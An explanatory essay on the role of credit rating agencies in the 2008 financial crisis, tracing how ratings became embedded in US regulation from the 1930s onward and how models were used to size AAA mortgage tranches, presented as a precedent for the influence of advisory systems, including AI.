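# Credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent for advisory power

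## What a credit rating is and what happened in 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, expressed as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt or how much the lenders are likely to lose. Three private companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue nearly all credit ratings. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest grade to tens of thousands of securities that banks had built from American home loans, then lowered the grades in bulk once homeowners stopped paying. The agencies had not made the loans and could not order anyone to buy the securities. But banks, pension funds and regulators had based many of their own decisions on the ratings, so the errors spread. The episode is therefore a useful case for studying advisory power, the influence a party has over outcomes when its formal role is only to give advice.

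### Bonds, defaults and the letter scale

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. Its issuer, which may be a company, a city or a national government, promises to pay holders interest during the loan and return the principal (the sum it borrowed) on a set date. Default means breaking that promise. The simplest case is a missed payment, but S&P also counts distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gets its creditors to accept less than it originally promised. Nearly 60% of the 145 corporate defaults worldwide in 2024 were distressed exchanges, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025).

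An investor can judge the risk of default by reading the issuer's accounts and questioning its managers, but this is slow, and a large fund may own thousands of bonds. A rating agency does the work once and publishes its judgment as a letter grade. About 100 agencies existed worldwide in 2010, according to *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, but by some accounts the three largest issued about 98% of all ratings.

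The table compares the two main scales, with meanings condensed from S&P Global Ratings' definitions (2025). Fitch uses essentially the same letters as S&P. The S&P and Moody's scales match only loosely at the bottom, because Moody's has no D and uses C for debts that are typically already in default (*Rating Symbols and Definitions*, 2023).

| S&P | Moody's | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Extremely strong capacity to pay |
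| AA | Aa | Very strong capacity |
| A | A | Strong, but somewhat more exposed to bad economic conditions |
| BBB | Baa | Adequate; bad conditions are more likely to weaken it |
| BB | Ba | Speculative; major uncertainties could leave the borrower unable to pay |
| B | B | Able to pay at present; bad conditions would probably impair that |
| CCC | Caa | Vulnerable now, and dependent on favourable conditions |
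| CC | Ca | No default yet, but S&P regards one as a virtual certainty |
| C | C | Highly vulnerable, with a weaker claim or lower expected recovery |
| D | (none) | In default |

S&P adds a plus or minus sign to the grades from AA to CCC, and Moody's adds a 1, 2 or 3. Investment grade ends at BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), the tenth-highest rating. Everything from BB+ down is speculative grade, or "junk".

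Default rates show no unusual jump at the investment-grade line. In S&P Global Ratings' historical figures, 0.91% of companies rated BBB defaulted within three years, against 4.17% at BB, 12.41% at B and 45.67% at CCC or CC. The rate rises roughly three- to fivefold at each of these steps. The largest proportional increase is across the investment-grade line, from BBB to BB, but it isn't large enough to be different in kind. BBB- matters so much mainly because so many people have written it into rules.

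### What the letters measure

S&P and Fitch mainly grade the probability of default. S&P Global Ratings describes the rating of a bond as an assessment of default risk, which may also take in the bond's place in the queue of creditors and the amount its holders would recover. Moody's grades expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost if default happens

Moody's ratings measure expected loss, which depends on both the chance of default and how much investors would recover. If two bonds each have a 2% chance of default, but holders would get back 80 cents on the dollar from the first and 20 cents from the second, the expected losses are 0.4% and 1.6%. By Moody's measure the second bond is four times as risky, even though both are equally likely to default. Moody's also used this measure before the crisis, when it described its long-term ratings as "intended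 to be measures of expected loss". Expected loss and default probability can diverge on securities that banks assemble from pools of loans, and Moody's may cap its rating on such a security, typically at three to five notches above the grade that default probability alone would justify.

On either measure, a rating is a ranking. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) explains that an AA bond is, in the agency's opinion, less likely to default than a BBB bond, but the grade is no guarantee and no exact probability. A ranking can be sound within one class of debt and still mislead across classes. Moody's now adds "(sf)", for structured finance, to every rating of a pooled security so that no one presumes the same grade will behave the same way on a pool of mortgages as on a company's bond. Ratings had no such mark before the crisis.

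Ratings also don't measure how easily a holder can sell a security. Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the official inquiry into the crisis that many regulators, including the SEC, had assumed AAA securities would stay liquid. "Such reliance was mistaken," she said, in testimony that appears in Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*. So some of the trouble came from regulators treating ratings as a measure of liquidity, which the agencies had never graded.

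Ratings had a decent record on company debt. According to S&P Global Ratings, all but one of the companies that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating at the start of the year were speculative grade. S&P was assessing its own ratings, and both it and its rivals have had notorious failures. Enron and WorldCom kept high ratings until a few days before they filed for bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service. Still, it was reasonable for investors to rely on ratings for ordinary corporate bonds. Their mistake was to expect AAA ratings to be as reliable for a newer kind of security with a much shorter history.

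### Mortgage securities and the crisis

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a bond whose payments come from a pool of home loans. The bank that arranges it divides the pool into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. If the bottom tranche covers 5% of the pool, investors in the tranches above it lose nothing until losses on the loans exceed 5%. A pool of doubtful loans can therefore yield some securities that look very safe.

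A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) applies the same slicing to a pool of other debts. Before 2008 those debts were often the riskier tranches of RMBS, which were hard to sell on their own, and the CDO gave them a new class of buyer.

A capital requirement is the share of an asset's value that a bank or insurer must fund with its owners' money so that it can absorb losses. At 8%, a bank with $100 million of bonds puts up $8 million and may borrow the rest. At 2%, the same $8 million supports $400 million of bonds. A rule that sets lower requirements for higher-rated bonds therefore gives the bank a reason to want a high rating, whatever it thinks of the bond.

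In the early 2000s, American lenders made more and more subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit) while house prices rose and lending standards fell. Wall Street banks pooled the loans and sold the resulting RMBS and CDOs, most of them rated AAA, to investors around the world. Moody's alone gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007; in early 2010, only six private-sector companies in the United States held that grade. House prices peaked in 2006, and defaults began to climb. From July 2007 the agencies downgraded mortgage securities in large batches, and lenders stopped renewing loans to institutions that had borrowed heavily to hold them, often through overnight loans. In March 2008 the government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. In September it took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed mortgages,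 let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and then rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. Credit markets seized up and a deep recession followed. By early 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

Accounts differ on how much responsibility the rating agencies bear for the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the ten-member panel that Congress created to explain the crisis, concluded in 2011 that the agencies' failures were "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and that the crisis could not have happened without them. Four members dissented, as Rusch noted in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. The majority also blamed lax mortgage lending, regulators who did not use their powers, banks with very little capital, and an unregulated derivatives market,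 so on its account the ratings were necessary to the crisis but far from sufficient. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that without top grades, banks could not have sold these securities on anything like the same scale. The Congressional Research Service came close to this claim in 2010, when it called the agencies' investment-grade ratings a critical part of the process of building RMBS and CDOs.

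### Three ways an opinion moves a decision

The agencies had told investors not to rely on the ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a US Senate investigation, reproduces an S&P disclaimer from the time of the crisis as an example of how the agencies tried to avoid liability to investors who relied on them. S&P Global Ratings still begins its definitions by warning that ratings are opinions, not statements of fact, and that users "should not rely on them in making any investment decision". It adds that it performs no audit and accepts no duty to verify the information it receives. It also describes a rating as one of several inputs for an investor to weigh, alongside the issuer's accounts, meetings with its managers and the investor's own research.

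The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that investors relied on ratings "often blindly", that some "were obligated to use them", and that regulators had tied capital standards to them. A wrong rating has different consequences in each case.

An opinion can influence people simply by persuading them. A fund manager sees that a bond has an A rating, compares the grade with her own view, and decides whether to buy. The disclaimer suits this case because she is free to discount the rating, though she may not bother to weigh it. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The grade was enough to reassure him, and nothing in his remark suggests that a rule kept him from looking.

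Private mandates and contracts can also refer to a rating. The trustees of a pension fund may let its managers hold only investment-grade bonds, or a lender may have the right to demand more collateral if the borrower's rating falls below a stated level (a rating trigger). The parties use their judgement when they agree to such a term. After that, a manager's own opinion of a bond does not affect whether she may keep it, although the parties can renegotiate if they see trouble coming in time.

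A law can also refer to a rating. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service, US savings institutions could not own bonds rated below investment grade. The institution and the seller cannot agree to ignore such a rule. Only a legislature or a regulator can change it, and until one does, it binds every institution of that type.

Suppose an agency wrongly lowers a sound bond from BBB- to BB+. An investor who uses ratings only as information can disagree, keep the bond and perhaps buy more at the lower price. A pension fund with an investment-grade mandate may have to sell, and a savings institution has to comply with the law, even if their managers know the agency is wrong. Likewise, a rating that is too high lets a bad bond into portfolios whose rules exist to keep bad bonds out. For the pension fund and the savings institution, the rating is an embedded output, meaning an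 adviser's output that a law, mandate or contract acts on without a fresh human judgement.

The record seldom shows which mechanism led to a given purchase. A bank that bought AAA mortgage securities in 2006 may have believed the rating, needed it to satisfy a client's mandate, or wanted the lower capital requirement, and quite possibly all three. *The Mortgage Machine*, the chapter on the lending boom in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, says many investors either preferred highly rated securities or faced regulations that encouraged them to buy such securities or restricted them to those, but it gives no figure for either group. So it is an open question how much of the damage came from ratings embedded in rules and mandates, and how much from ratings that people merely believed.

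The role of credit rating agencies in the 2008 crisis bears on the more general question of how much trust a party needs if it only advises. The usual answer is that it needs less than a party that acts, because somebody else makes the decision and can catch mistakes. People give the same answer about AI systems that score or recommend but do not act. This answer assumes that a person stands between the advice and the outcome and is both able and inclined to disagree. In the bond market of 2007, many investors were not inclined to disagree with the ratings, and others were bound by their investment mandates or by law to rely on them.

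## 1909 to 2006: how published opinions became a legal test

For about twenty years after the first bond ratings appeared, no rule required anyone to consult them, and investors paid for them because they found them useful. By 2006, American banks, insurers, brokers, savings institutions, money market funds and pension funds all operated under rules that cited ratings. Regulators had adopted ratings without an overall plan, to solve one problem at a time, usually after a wave of failures and often because another regulator had already done so.

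### A manual for investors

American merchants sold each other credit opinions long before anyone graded a bond. Lewis Tappan, a silk merchant ruined in the crisis of 1837, had kept detailed notes on how reliably his customers paid. In 1841 he founded the Mercantile Agency, which sold such information to other merchants. John Moody, a Wall Street analyst, later applied the same idea to railroad bonds. Railroads were among the country's largest companies and borrowed constantly, but the law did not yet require them to disclose much. Moody took the operating and financial statistics that other analysts had compiled and reduced them to one symbol per bond. He published the result in 1909 as *Analysis of Railroad Investments*.

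Some of Moody's colleagues thought he was giving away valuable secrets. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999), a law article that reconstructs much of this history, reports that one old trader advised him to trade on his information: "don't be a philanthropist. There's no money in it!" But Moody had gone insolvent in 1907 and had no capital to trade with, so he sold the book.

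Poor's Publishing Company followed Moody's into rating bonds in 1916, Standard Statistics in the early 1920s and Fitch in 1924 (Poor's and Standard merged in 1941 to form S&P). By 1924 Moody's ratings covered nearly the whole American bond market. Subscribers paid for all four agencies' ratings. Companies that disliked their grades complained, and some showed the agency's analyst figures that the public could not see. Starting an agency cost little, and one with a poor record would have struggled to sell its next manual. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) describes this as a market test that the agencies passed, since investors were free not to buy.

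Judges were the first to give ratings legal weight. A trustee must invest other people's money prudently, and when beneficiaries sued over a bond that had gone bad, the trustee could point to its rating. In 1922 a Pennsylvania court held that a trust had acted properly in buying certain bonds, and cited their A rating in Moody's manual for 1914. Judges weighed ratings as evidence, and no court required trustees to consult them. But *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival study of the SEC's role, reports that the economic historians Marc Flandreau and Joanna Kinga Sławatyniec trace regulators' later dependence on ratings to such cases.

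### Bank regulators borrow the letters

The agencies performed poorly in the Depression. In 1929 all four gave their top grade to a bond of the Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific railroad that was in default by 1934. They lowered hundreds of other ratings only after market prices had fallen. Bank regulators nevertheless began to base rules on ratings during these years.

In September 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises nationally chartered banks, let them value any bond rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid. For lower-rated bonds, they had to write off part of the fall in value. Bond prices had fallen so far that a bank might look insolvent if it valued its whole portfolio at market prices. Suppose a bank had paid $1,000 for a bond that now sold for $700. It could keep the bond on its books at $1,000 if the rating was BBB, but if the rating was BB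 it had to start recognising the $300 loss, which reduced its owners' equity. Many state banking superintendents adopted the same plan.

The second ruling went further. The Banking Act of 1935 restricted national banks to "investment securities" and left the Comptroller to define the term. In February 1936 he prohibited them from buying any security that was "distinctly and predominantly speculative". According to a note to the ruling, banks would find these terms in "recognized rating manuals", and a doubtful bond needed the support of at least two. The note did not name the manuals, but White thinks everyone in the small banking world of the 1930s understood them to be those of Moody's, Poor's, Standard and Fitch.

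More than 1,000 of roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the new test. Bankers protested that the ruling favoured large companies over sound ones, and warned that it would give banks a false sense of security because ratings reflected past performance. The Missouri Bankers Association called the delegation of judgement to private agencies unprecedented and "wholly unwarranted by their records in the past". The Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, replied in May that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments and that he had no intention of delegating that responsibility to the rating services.

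O'Connor was only half right. Directors still had to answer for buying a bad BBB bond, but they could no longer buy a BB bond even if they had studied it and judged it sound. In that case, the agencies' judgement had replaced their own.

The Comptroller wanted banks to hold safe bonds, and relying on the agencies' ratings spared him from hiring staff to judge thousands of issues. White finds the decision understandable but also regards it as a turning point. The agencies now had guaranteed customers, and their judgements had the force of law.

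The bond market adjusted quickly. Before 1936 the agencies had rated bonds only after issue, but issuers now wanted a rating beforehand because banks would need one. Gilbert Harold, who published a study of bond ratings in 1938, wrote that it was almost impossible to sell a bank a bond rated below BBB. The rule also affected investors it did not cover. Because banks held over a third of all outstanding bonds in 1945, even an investor who did his own credit analysis needed to know which bonds banks could own.

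Accounts differ on what happened to the wording. White says regulators removed the phrase "recognized rating manuals" in 1938 but kept the line between investment grade and speculative bonds, so the agencies' ratings remained the standard in practice. A 1974 report cited in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* describes a 1938 agreement among bank regulators as requiring banks to consult the manuals. In both accounts, banks kept using ratings to decide what they could buy.

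Insurance regulators were the next to use ratings. From 1951 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate their rules, set capital requirements for insurers' bonds that rose with each step down the rating scale. An insurer could still buy a BB bond, but it needed more of its owners' money to do so. Like the Comptroller, the commissioners had to judge the safety of large bond portfolios, and ratings were a ready-made measure. Later regulators used both this graduated design and the single cutoff of the 1936 ruling.

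### The SEC's 1975 capital rule

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for its customers and for itself. It often holds customers' money, so its failure can cost them their savings. Since 1942 the SEC had limited a broker-dealer's debts to 20 times its net capital. To calculate that capital, the firm had to discount the value of its securities by a percentage called a "haircut". With a 5% haircut, for example, $10 million of bonds counts as $9.5 million. The SEC set the haircuts without using ratings, and it exempted members of the main stock exchanges, which had their own capital rules. The New York Stock Exchange's capital rules had relied on ratings since 1939.

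In the late 1960s, trading volumes outgrew what many brokers' offices could process. More than a hundred firms failed or merged into others, and the New York exchange's fund for repaying customers of bankrupt members nearly ran out. The SEC decided to write one capital rule for the whole industry. Its detailed draft of late 1972 did not mention ratings. According to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, the idea of using them came from letters the SEC received during the public consultation. Thirteen of the 151 letters mentioned the agencies, and nine recommended making their ratings mandatory. Firms close to the New York exchange were the first to propose it, in effect asking the SEC to extend their own rule to everyone else.

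Several SEC officials disliked the idea. Marc Berman, of the division drafting the rule, preferred to use market prices. The SEC had also just investigated the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad. A rating service connected with Moody's had rated the railroad's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the collapse, although the service's staff had known for months that the company was in danger. In September 1973 Lee Pickard, the official most involved in the rule, said the SEC's staff were "still not certain" about requiring ratings, because the SEC had traditionally avoided commenting on individual securities.

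Two months later the SEC proposed this. The haircut on some securities would depend on a rating from at least one "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. The final rule, published in June 1975, required ratings from two, possibly to guard against generous ratings. (Partnoy dates the rule to 1973, the year it was proposed.) The SEC did not define the term or say then which agencies qualified, but in March 1976 it named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as NRSROs in a letter to Lehman Brothers.

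White argues that the SEC overruled its own doubters because it wanted capital to reflect the riskiness of a firm's bonds, as insurance regulators already did, and that it created the NRSRO category because references to "ratings" left it unclear whose ratings counted. Archival evidence suggests that convenience also mattered. The SEC was under pressure to find a method that needed little staff time, and other bodies had used ratings for years without obvious trouble. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* also found no sign that anyone in government considered how the rule would affect competition among rating agencies.

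A new agency needed national recognition to become a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO), but regulated investors had little use for its ratings until it was one. From 1975 to 2000 the SEC admitted only four more agencies, and it never published its criteria. Mergers reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000. After Enron's collapse led Congress to ask questions, the SEC admitted Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), a Canadian agency, in 2003 and the insurance specialist A.M. Best in 2005. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 required a formal and open application process and barred the SEC from influencing the ratings.

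### From one rule to hundreds

Once the NRSRO category existed, other regulators could refer to it. By 1999, Partnoy had counted more than 1,000 citations of the term in a legal database of securities regulation, and others in banking, insurance, pension and real estate materials. Some rules used ratings to reduce paperwork. For example, a company could register a bond issue on a shorter form if one NRSRO rated it investment grade. The rules that mattered most for the crisis determined which investors could buy which securities.

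The Secondary Mortgage Market Enhancement Act of 1984 was the most important of these for mortgage securities. Nearly all RMBS then came from Ginnie Mae, a federal agency, or from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and all three guaranteed investors against homeowners' defaults. Congress wanted private firms to issue RMBS too, but they had no such guarantee to offer. Investors could not examine thousands of borrowers, and state laws restricted which securities many institutions could buy. The Act lifted many of those restrictions for mortgage securities that at least one NRSRO rated in its top two categories. A high rating therefore served much the same purpose as a government-backed guarantee, although the rating agency did not promise to cover investors' losses.

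By 1989 hundreds of savings institutions had failed, and some institutions had invested heavily in junk bonds. That year Congress prohibited savings institutions from acquiring or keeping corporate bonds below investment grade, and gave them until July 1994 to sell those they had. Investment grade meant a rating in one of the top four categories from at least one NRSRO. The 1936 ruling had covered purchases, but under the 1989 law an institution could also be barred from keeping a bond it had bought legally, solely because the agencies had downgraded it.

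The SEC next turned to money market funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt and let them withdraw it at any time, so even a small loss can cause a rush of withdrawals. In 1991 it tightened the limits on what these funds could hold, using the NRSROs' top two short-term grades. The Securities Industry Association, a trade body for brokers, had objected the year before that the agencies had not designed their categories as regulatory tools, that they changed their criteria, and that they did not all weigh the same criteria equally. The objection was serious because an agency that revises its method also changes what a rule based on its ratings permits, and no regulator has to approve the change.

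The federal government began supervising pension funds in 1974, and in 1988 Labor Department rules brought NRSRO ratings into the investment decisions of plans that promise workers a fixed pension.

Many of these rules required a rating from "at least one" NRSRO, so if two agencies disagreed about a bond, the more favourable rating was enough.

### What a change of letter was worth

In November 2001 the four federal regulators of banks and savings institutions issued a joint rule on how much capital banks needed for securitisations, the securities made from pools of loans. The older international standard, agreed in 1988, did not distinguish well between a tranche that would absorb the first losses on a pool and one that would absorb the last. Ratings offered a way to tell them apart. The rule gave each tranche a risk weight according to its rating, and applied it to the basic 8% requirement:

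capital = amount held × risk weight × 8%

| Rating of the tranche | Risk weight | Capital on $100 million | Holdings that $8 million of capital could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million | $500 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million | $200 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million | $100 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million | $50 million |

Tranches below BB could need much more, in some cases a dollar of capital for every dollar held.

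Capital is expensive because a bank's owners expect a higher return than its lenders do. Suppose the difference is 10 percentage points a year. A bank with $100 million of BBB tranches needs $6.4 million more capital than one with $100 million of AAA tranches, and that capital costs it an extra $640,000 a year. The BBB tranches would have to pay 0.64 percentage points more interest just to cover this. Holding BB tranches instead of BBB would cost another $800,000 a year.

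These costs rise in jumps. A tranche that falls from AAA to AA- needs no extra capital, but one more notch, to A+, multiplies the requirement by 2.5. A fall from BBB+ to BBB- changes nothing, but the next notch doubles the requirement. The default rates in the previous section showed no such jumps, so a bank had good reason to care which side of a line a security fell on, even when the difference in risk was slight.

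Under the rule, a AAA rating reduced the capital a bank needed for mortgage securities but not for ordinary corporate bonds, which still had a risk weight of 100% whatever their grade. With $8 million of capital, a bank could therefore hold $100 million of AAA corporate bonds or $500 million of AAA mortgage securities. Home loans that a bank kept generally had a risk weight of 50%, which meant $4 million of capital per $100 million of loans. If the bank sold those loans and bought the same amount of AAA securities backed by similar ones, it needed only $1.6 million.

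Some of that reduction was justified, because a senior tranche is safer than the pool behind it. But the calculation depended on the rating being right. If a tranche rated AAA deserved BBB, the bank held a fifth of the capital that regulators thought necessary. If the agencies made the same mistake on thousands of securities, every bank that owned them would be short of capital at the same time.

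Basel II, the international standard that banking supervisors agreed in 2004, extended the approach to much of the world. In its standardised version, the risk weight on a company's debt ranged from 20% for the best ratings to 150% for those below BB-. Debt of an unrated company had a weight of 100%, so a very weak company was better off without a rating. A BB securitisation tranche had a weight of 350%, or $28 million of capital per $100 million held. Large banks could use their own risk models for most loans, but they had to use ratings for rated securitisations. European banks began to switch to Basel II in 2007. American commercial banks were still under the 2001 rule when they bought their mortgage securities during the boom.

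### Mandates, loan terms and rating triggers

Private parties were writing ratings into their agreements over the same period. Trustees can't easily check each decision a fund manager makes, so their mandate can require every bond in the portfolio to be investment grade. That requirement is easy to check and stops the manager from chasing high returns with junk bonds.

A mandate that bars junk bonds limits a fund's risk only as long as ratings track risk. By the 1990s banks were selling products designed to separate the two. A fund that could not own a junk bond might buy an option on one from a highly rated bank. "Here the call option is investment grade and the underlying is not," as a Merrill Lynch executive put it in a passage Partnoy quotes. Another product paid investors a high return on a basket of junk bonds held in a trust. S&P at first insisted on rating the trust by its weakest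 bond, but the bankers found ways to get a higher rating. Funds could then take risks their trustees had meant to rule out and still comply with their mandates.

Lenders used rating triggers, loan terms tied to the borrower's credit rating, to protect themselves after making a loan. A mild trigger raises the interest rate. On a $500 million loan, an increase of half a percentage point costs the borrower $2.5 million a year. A stronger trigger makes the borrower hand over collateral, or lets the lender demand the whole $500 million at once. Such a term makes sense for each lender because it offers a way out before the borrower's position gets worse. But if many lenders have one, a single downgrade can set off all their demands on the same day, when the borrower is least able to raise the money.

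Enron had agreed to terms of this kind. In November 2001, after S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the company disclosed that it might have to repay a $690 million debt early. Critics in Congress later asked why the agencies had waited so long to cut Enron to junk. Part of the difficulty is that, under such terms, a downgrade may bring on the default that the agency is trying to predict.

Many company contracts and bond covenants (the promises a borrower makes to its bondholders) contain rating triggers (Kisgen 2018). A regulator could search its own rulebook for references to ratings, but there was no complete list of these private triggers, so nobody could add up all the payments that a given downgrade would set off.

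Companies had reason to consider their ratings when making business decisions. Kisgen studied changes that Moody's made to its rating methods in 2006, and found that the companies most affected changed how they raised money and how much they invested, even without a change in their underlying business.

### Why the agencies had authority

The traditional explanation of why investors and issuers paid so much attention to a few private firms is reputation. A borrower knows more about its own finances than its lenders do, so both sides benefit from a trustworthy outsider who can certify the debt. The outsider is believable as long as it would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by selling a false grade. On this account, Moody's and S&P lasted for most of a century because their ratings were good, and would have lost their customers otherwise. The agencies described themselves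 this way too.

Partnoy thinks this fits the 1920s but not what came after. His alternative explanation is the regulatory licence, the value that a rating has because rules require it, apart from any information it carries. He imagines a company that grades meat. At first, shoppers trust its grades only because they have proved accurate. Then the government allows people to buy only Grade A meat and lets only a few approved companies award the grade. Sellers now have to pay for the grade even if shoppers have stopped believing it. The company can give Grade A to worse meat without losing business, as long as it keeps its approval.

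The timing supports him to some extent. Ratings became more important in the 1930s and again after the mid-1970s, when regulators were adding rules, even though the agencies had recently failed to predict major defaults both times. Between 1940 and 1973, when he finds no major new rule, the importance of ratings hardly grew. But a crisis also makes investors worry more about who will repay them, and that alone could increase demand for ratings. Richard Sylla, a historian of finance, regards the SEC's decision to designate NRSROs as a minor detail and gives more weight to the useful work of the agencies' analysts.

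A third explanation, associated with the political scientist Timothy Sinclair, is that the agencies have authority because people in the markets share a belief about what ratings are. Mennillo and Sinclair's *A hard nut to crack* argues that investors and regulators treat ratings as neutral measurements, when they are judgements that a group of analysts reaches by deliberation. A reference point is useful only if most people use the same one, so the market tends to settle on a few agencies, and a newcomer can't displace them just by being more accurate. This would explain why the three largest agencies still held over 90% of a world market of more than 80 firms after the crisis. Shared belief would also explain why investors who were under no legal obligation trusted AAA mortgage securities. But the explanation is hard to test, because almost any continued use of ratings can be attributed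 to shared belief.

When S&P and Moody's downgraded Chrysler's debt in 1991, the company's interest costs rose by $38 million a year. Like other ordinary market reactions, this increase doesn't show whether lenders learned something new about Chrysler or faced rules that made its debt more costly to hold. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which the legal status of a rating changes but the information in it does not.

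The SEC's approval of DBRS in February 2003 was such a case. DBRS already published ratings, and from that month they also counted for regulatory purposes. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) compared DBRS's rating of each company with those of the agencies the SEC had approved earlier, and tracked the company's bond yields after the decision. A company's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which its DBRS rating was higher, which is $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. The effect was larger for bonds near the investment-grade line, as the licence account predicts.

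Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect came mainly from cases in which DBRS was the more favourable agency. That makes sense if the rules were responsible, because under many of them one good rating was enough for a bond to qualify. If the SEC's approval had simply given investors more confidence in DBRS, which would fit the other two explanations, its low ratings should have mattered as much as its high ones. The result is good evidence that the licence was worth money, but it doesn't show that the licence accounts for most of the agencies' influence or that it made ratings worse.

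Behr, Kisgen and Taillard took up the second question in *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (2016). They compared companies that received the same rating before and after the SEC's action of June 1975. Defaults and other signs of financial decline were more common among those rated afterwards, and companies first rated Baa were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade later on. This is what Partnoy's theory predicts for an agency with a protected position. But the comparison can't isolate the rule's effect, because the late 1970s and 1980s were hard on many companies and the agencies had begun charging issuers for ratings only a few years before the rule. White, however, cites two studies which found that the agencies' standards, if anything, became stricter from the 1970s onwards.

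Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors instead of issuers, became an NRSRO at the end of 2007. Its ratings therefore offer a way to study the effect of NRSRO status separately from that of issuers' fees. In *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (2016), Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared its ratings before and after the change, using Moody's as a benchmark. If legal status alone makes an agency careless, Egan-Jones's ratings should have become less informative, but they found no such decline. The evidence comes from only one small firm, and dissatisfied investors could still cancel their subscriptions. Moody's and S&P had the same legal status but were paid by the issuers whose debt they rated.

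## 1996 to 2006: how rating models turned risky mortgages into AAA securities

Until 1996, S&P rated pools of mortgages with a points system, in which analysts scored the features of each loan and used the scores to set the cushion against losses. That year it switched to a statistical model that estimated each loan's probability of default from the histories of about 250,000 earlier loans. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005, describes the change in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). Over the next decade the agencies used models to decide how much of a pool banks could sell as AAA, and therefore how little capital the buyers had to hold.

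### Sizing the AAA tranche

A bank that wanted a rating sent S&P a data file on its loans. By 2003 a typical file covered a thousand mortgages, or ten thousand or more for some home equity pools, and listed at least 85 facts about each loan. No analyst could read it all, so S&P ran the file through its model, LEVELS, which estimated how each loan would perform and combined the estimates into a figure for the whole pool.

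The next step was to set the order in which the tranches would bear losses. That order gave each tranche a cushion equal to the share of the pool that ranked below it.

The agency then compared the risk of each tranche with its benchmark for each rating. Moody's used expected loss, and its five-year benchmark for Aaa was under 0.0016%, or less than $16 on $1 million invested. S&P and Fitch used the probability of default. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces the default rates that Fitch took from its records of corporate bonds and used in its CDO model. Over ten years, the rate was 0.19% for AAA and 3.74% for BBB. The annual rates for all ten investment grades fall between 0.02% and 0.75%, so a small error in the estimated risk can move a tranche by several grades.

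Finally, the bank made the AAA tranche as large as the benchmark allowed. If a $1 billion pool needed a 20% cushion for AAA, the bank could sell $800 million of AAA securities. It had little reason to sell less, because investors accepted lower interest on those securities than on lower tranches. Bankers could also find the limit themselves. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, report that the people who designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely rating before they asked for one. Moody's also published its models for RMBS and CDOs, according to a US Department of Justice document on the company.

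A bank could therefore rearrange a deal until it barely passed, which left no margin for error in the model. Banks also had a reason to look for loans whose risk the model understated, because they could build larger AAA tranches from them.

S&P's committees on corporate bonds voted on each rating. For a mortgage pool, the committee only confirmed that the analysts had followed the right steps, and it did not vote on the result. (CDO analysts had more latitude, and Griffin and Tang found that the agency they studied usually approved a larger AAA tranche than its model supported.)

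### A two-loan example

An analyst can rate one company's bond without considering other bonds, but to rate a tranche she also needs the default correlation, the degree to which debts in a pool tend to default together. Coval and colleagues explain its effect with an example of two bonds, which works equally well with loans.

Take two loans of $1, each with a 10% chance of default, and suppose that a defaulted loan pays nothing. A bank pools them and sells two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche loses only if both do. If p is the probability that one loan defaults and ρ is the default correlation, then:

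probability that both default = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that both loans default if their defaults are independent. The rest is the extra chance of a joint default because the loans share some risk, such as a local employer or housing market. At ρ = 1 the expression equals p, because two loans that always default together are no safer than one.

| Default correlation (ρ) | Chance that the senior tranche loses | Chance that the junior tranche loses |
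|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The two chances add up to 20% in every row, so the expected loss on the pool is always 20 cents. Tranching moves risk from the senior holder to the junior holder without removing any, and the correlation determines how much it moves.

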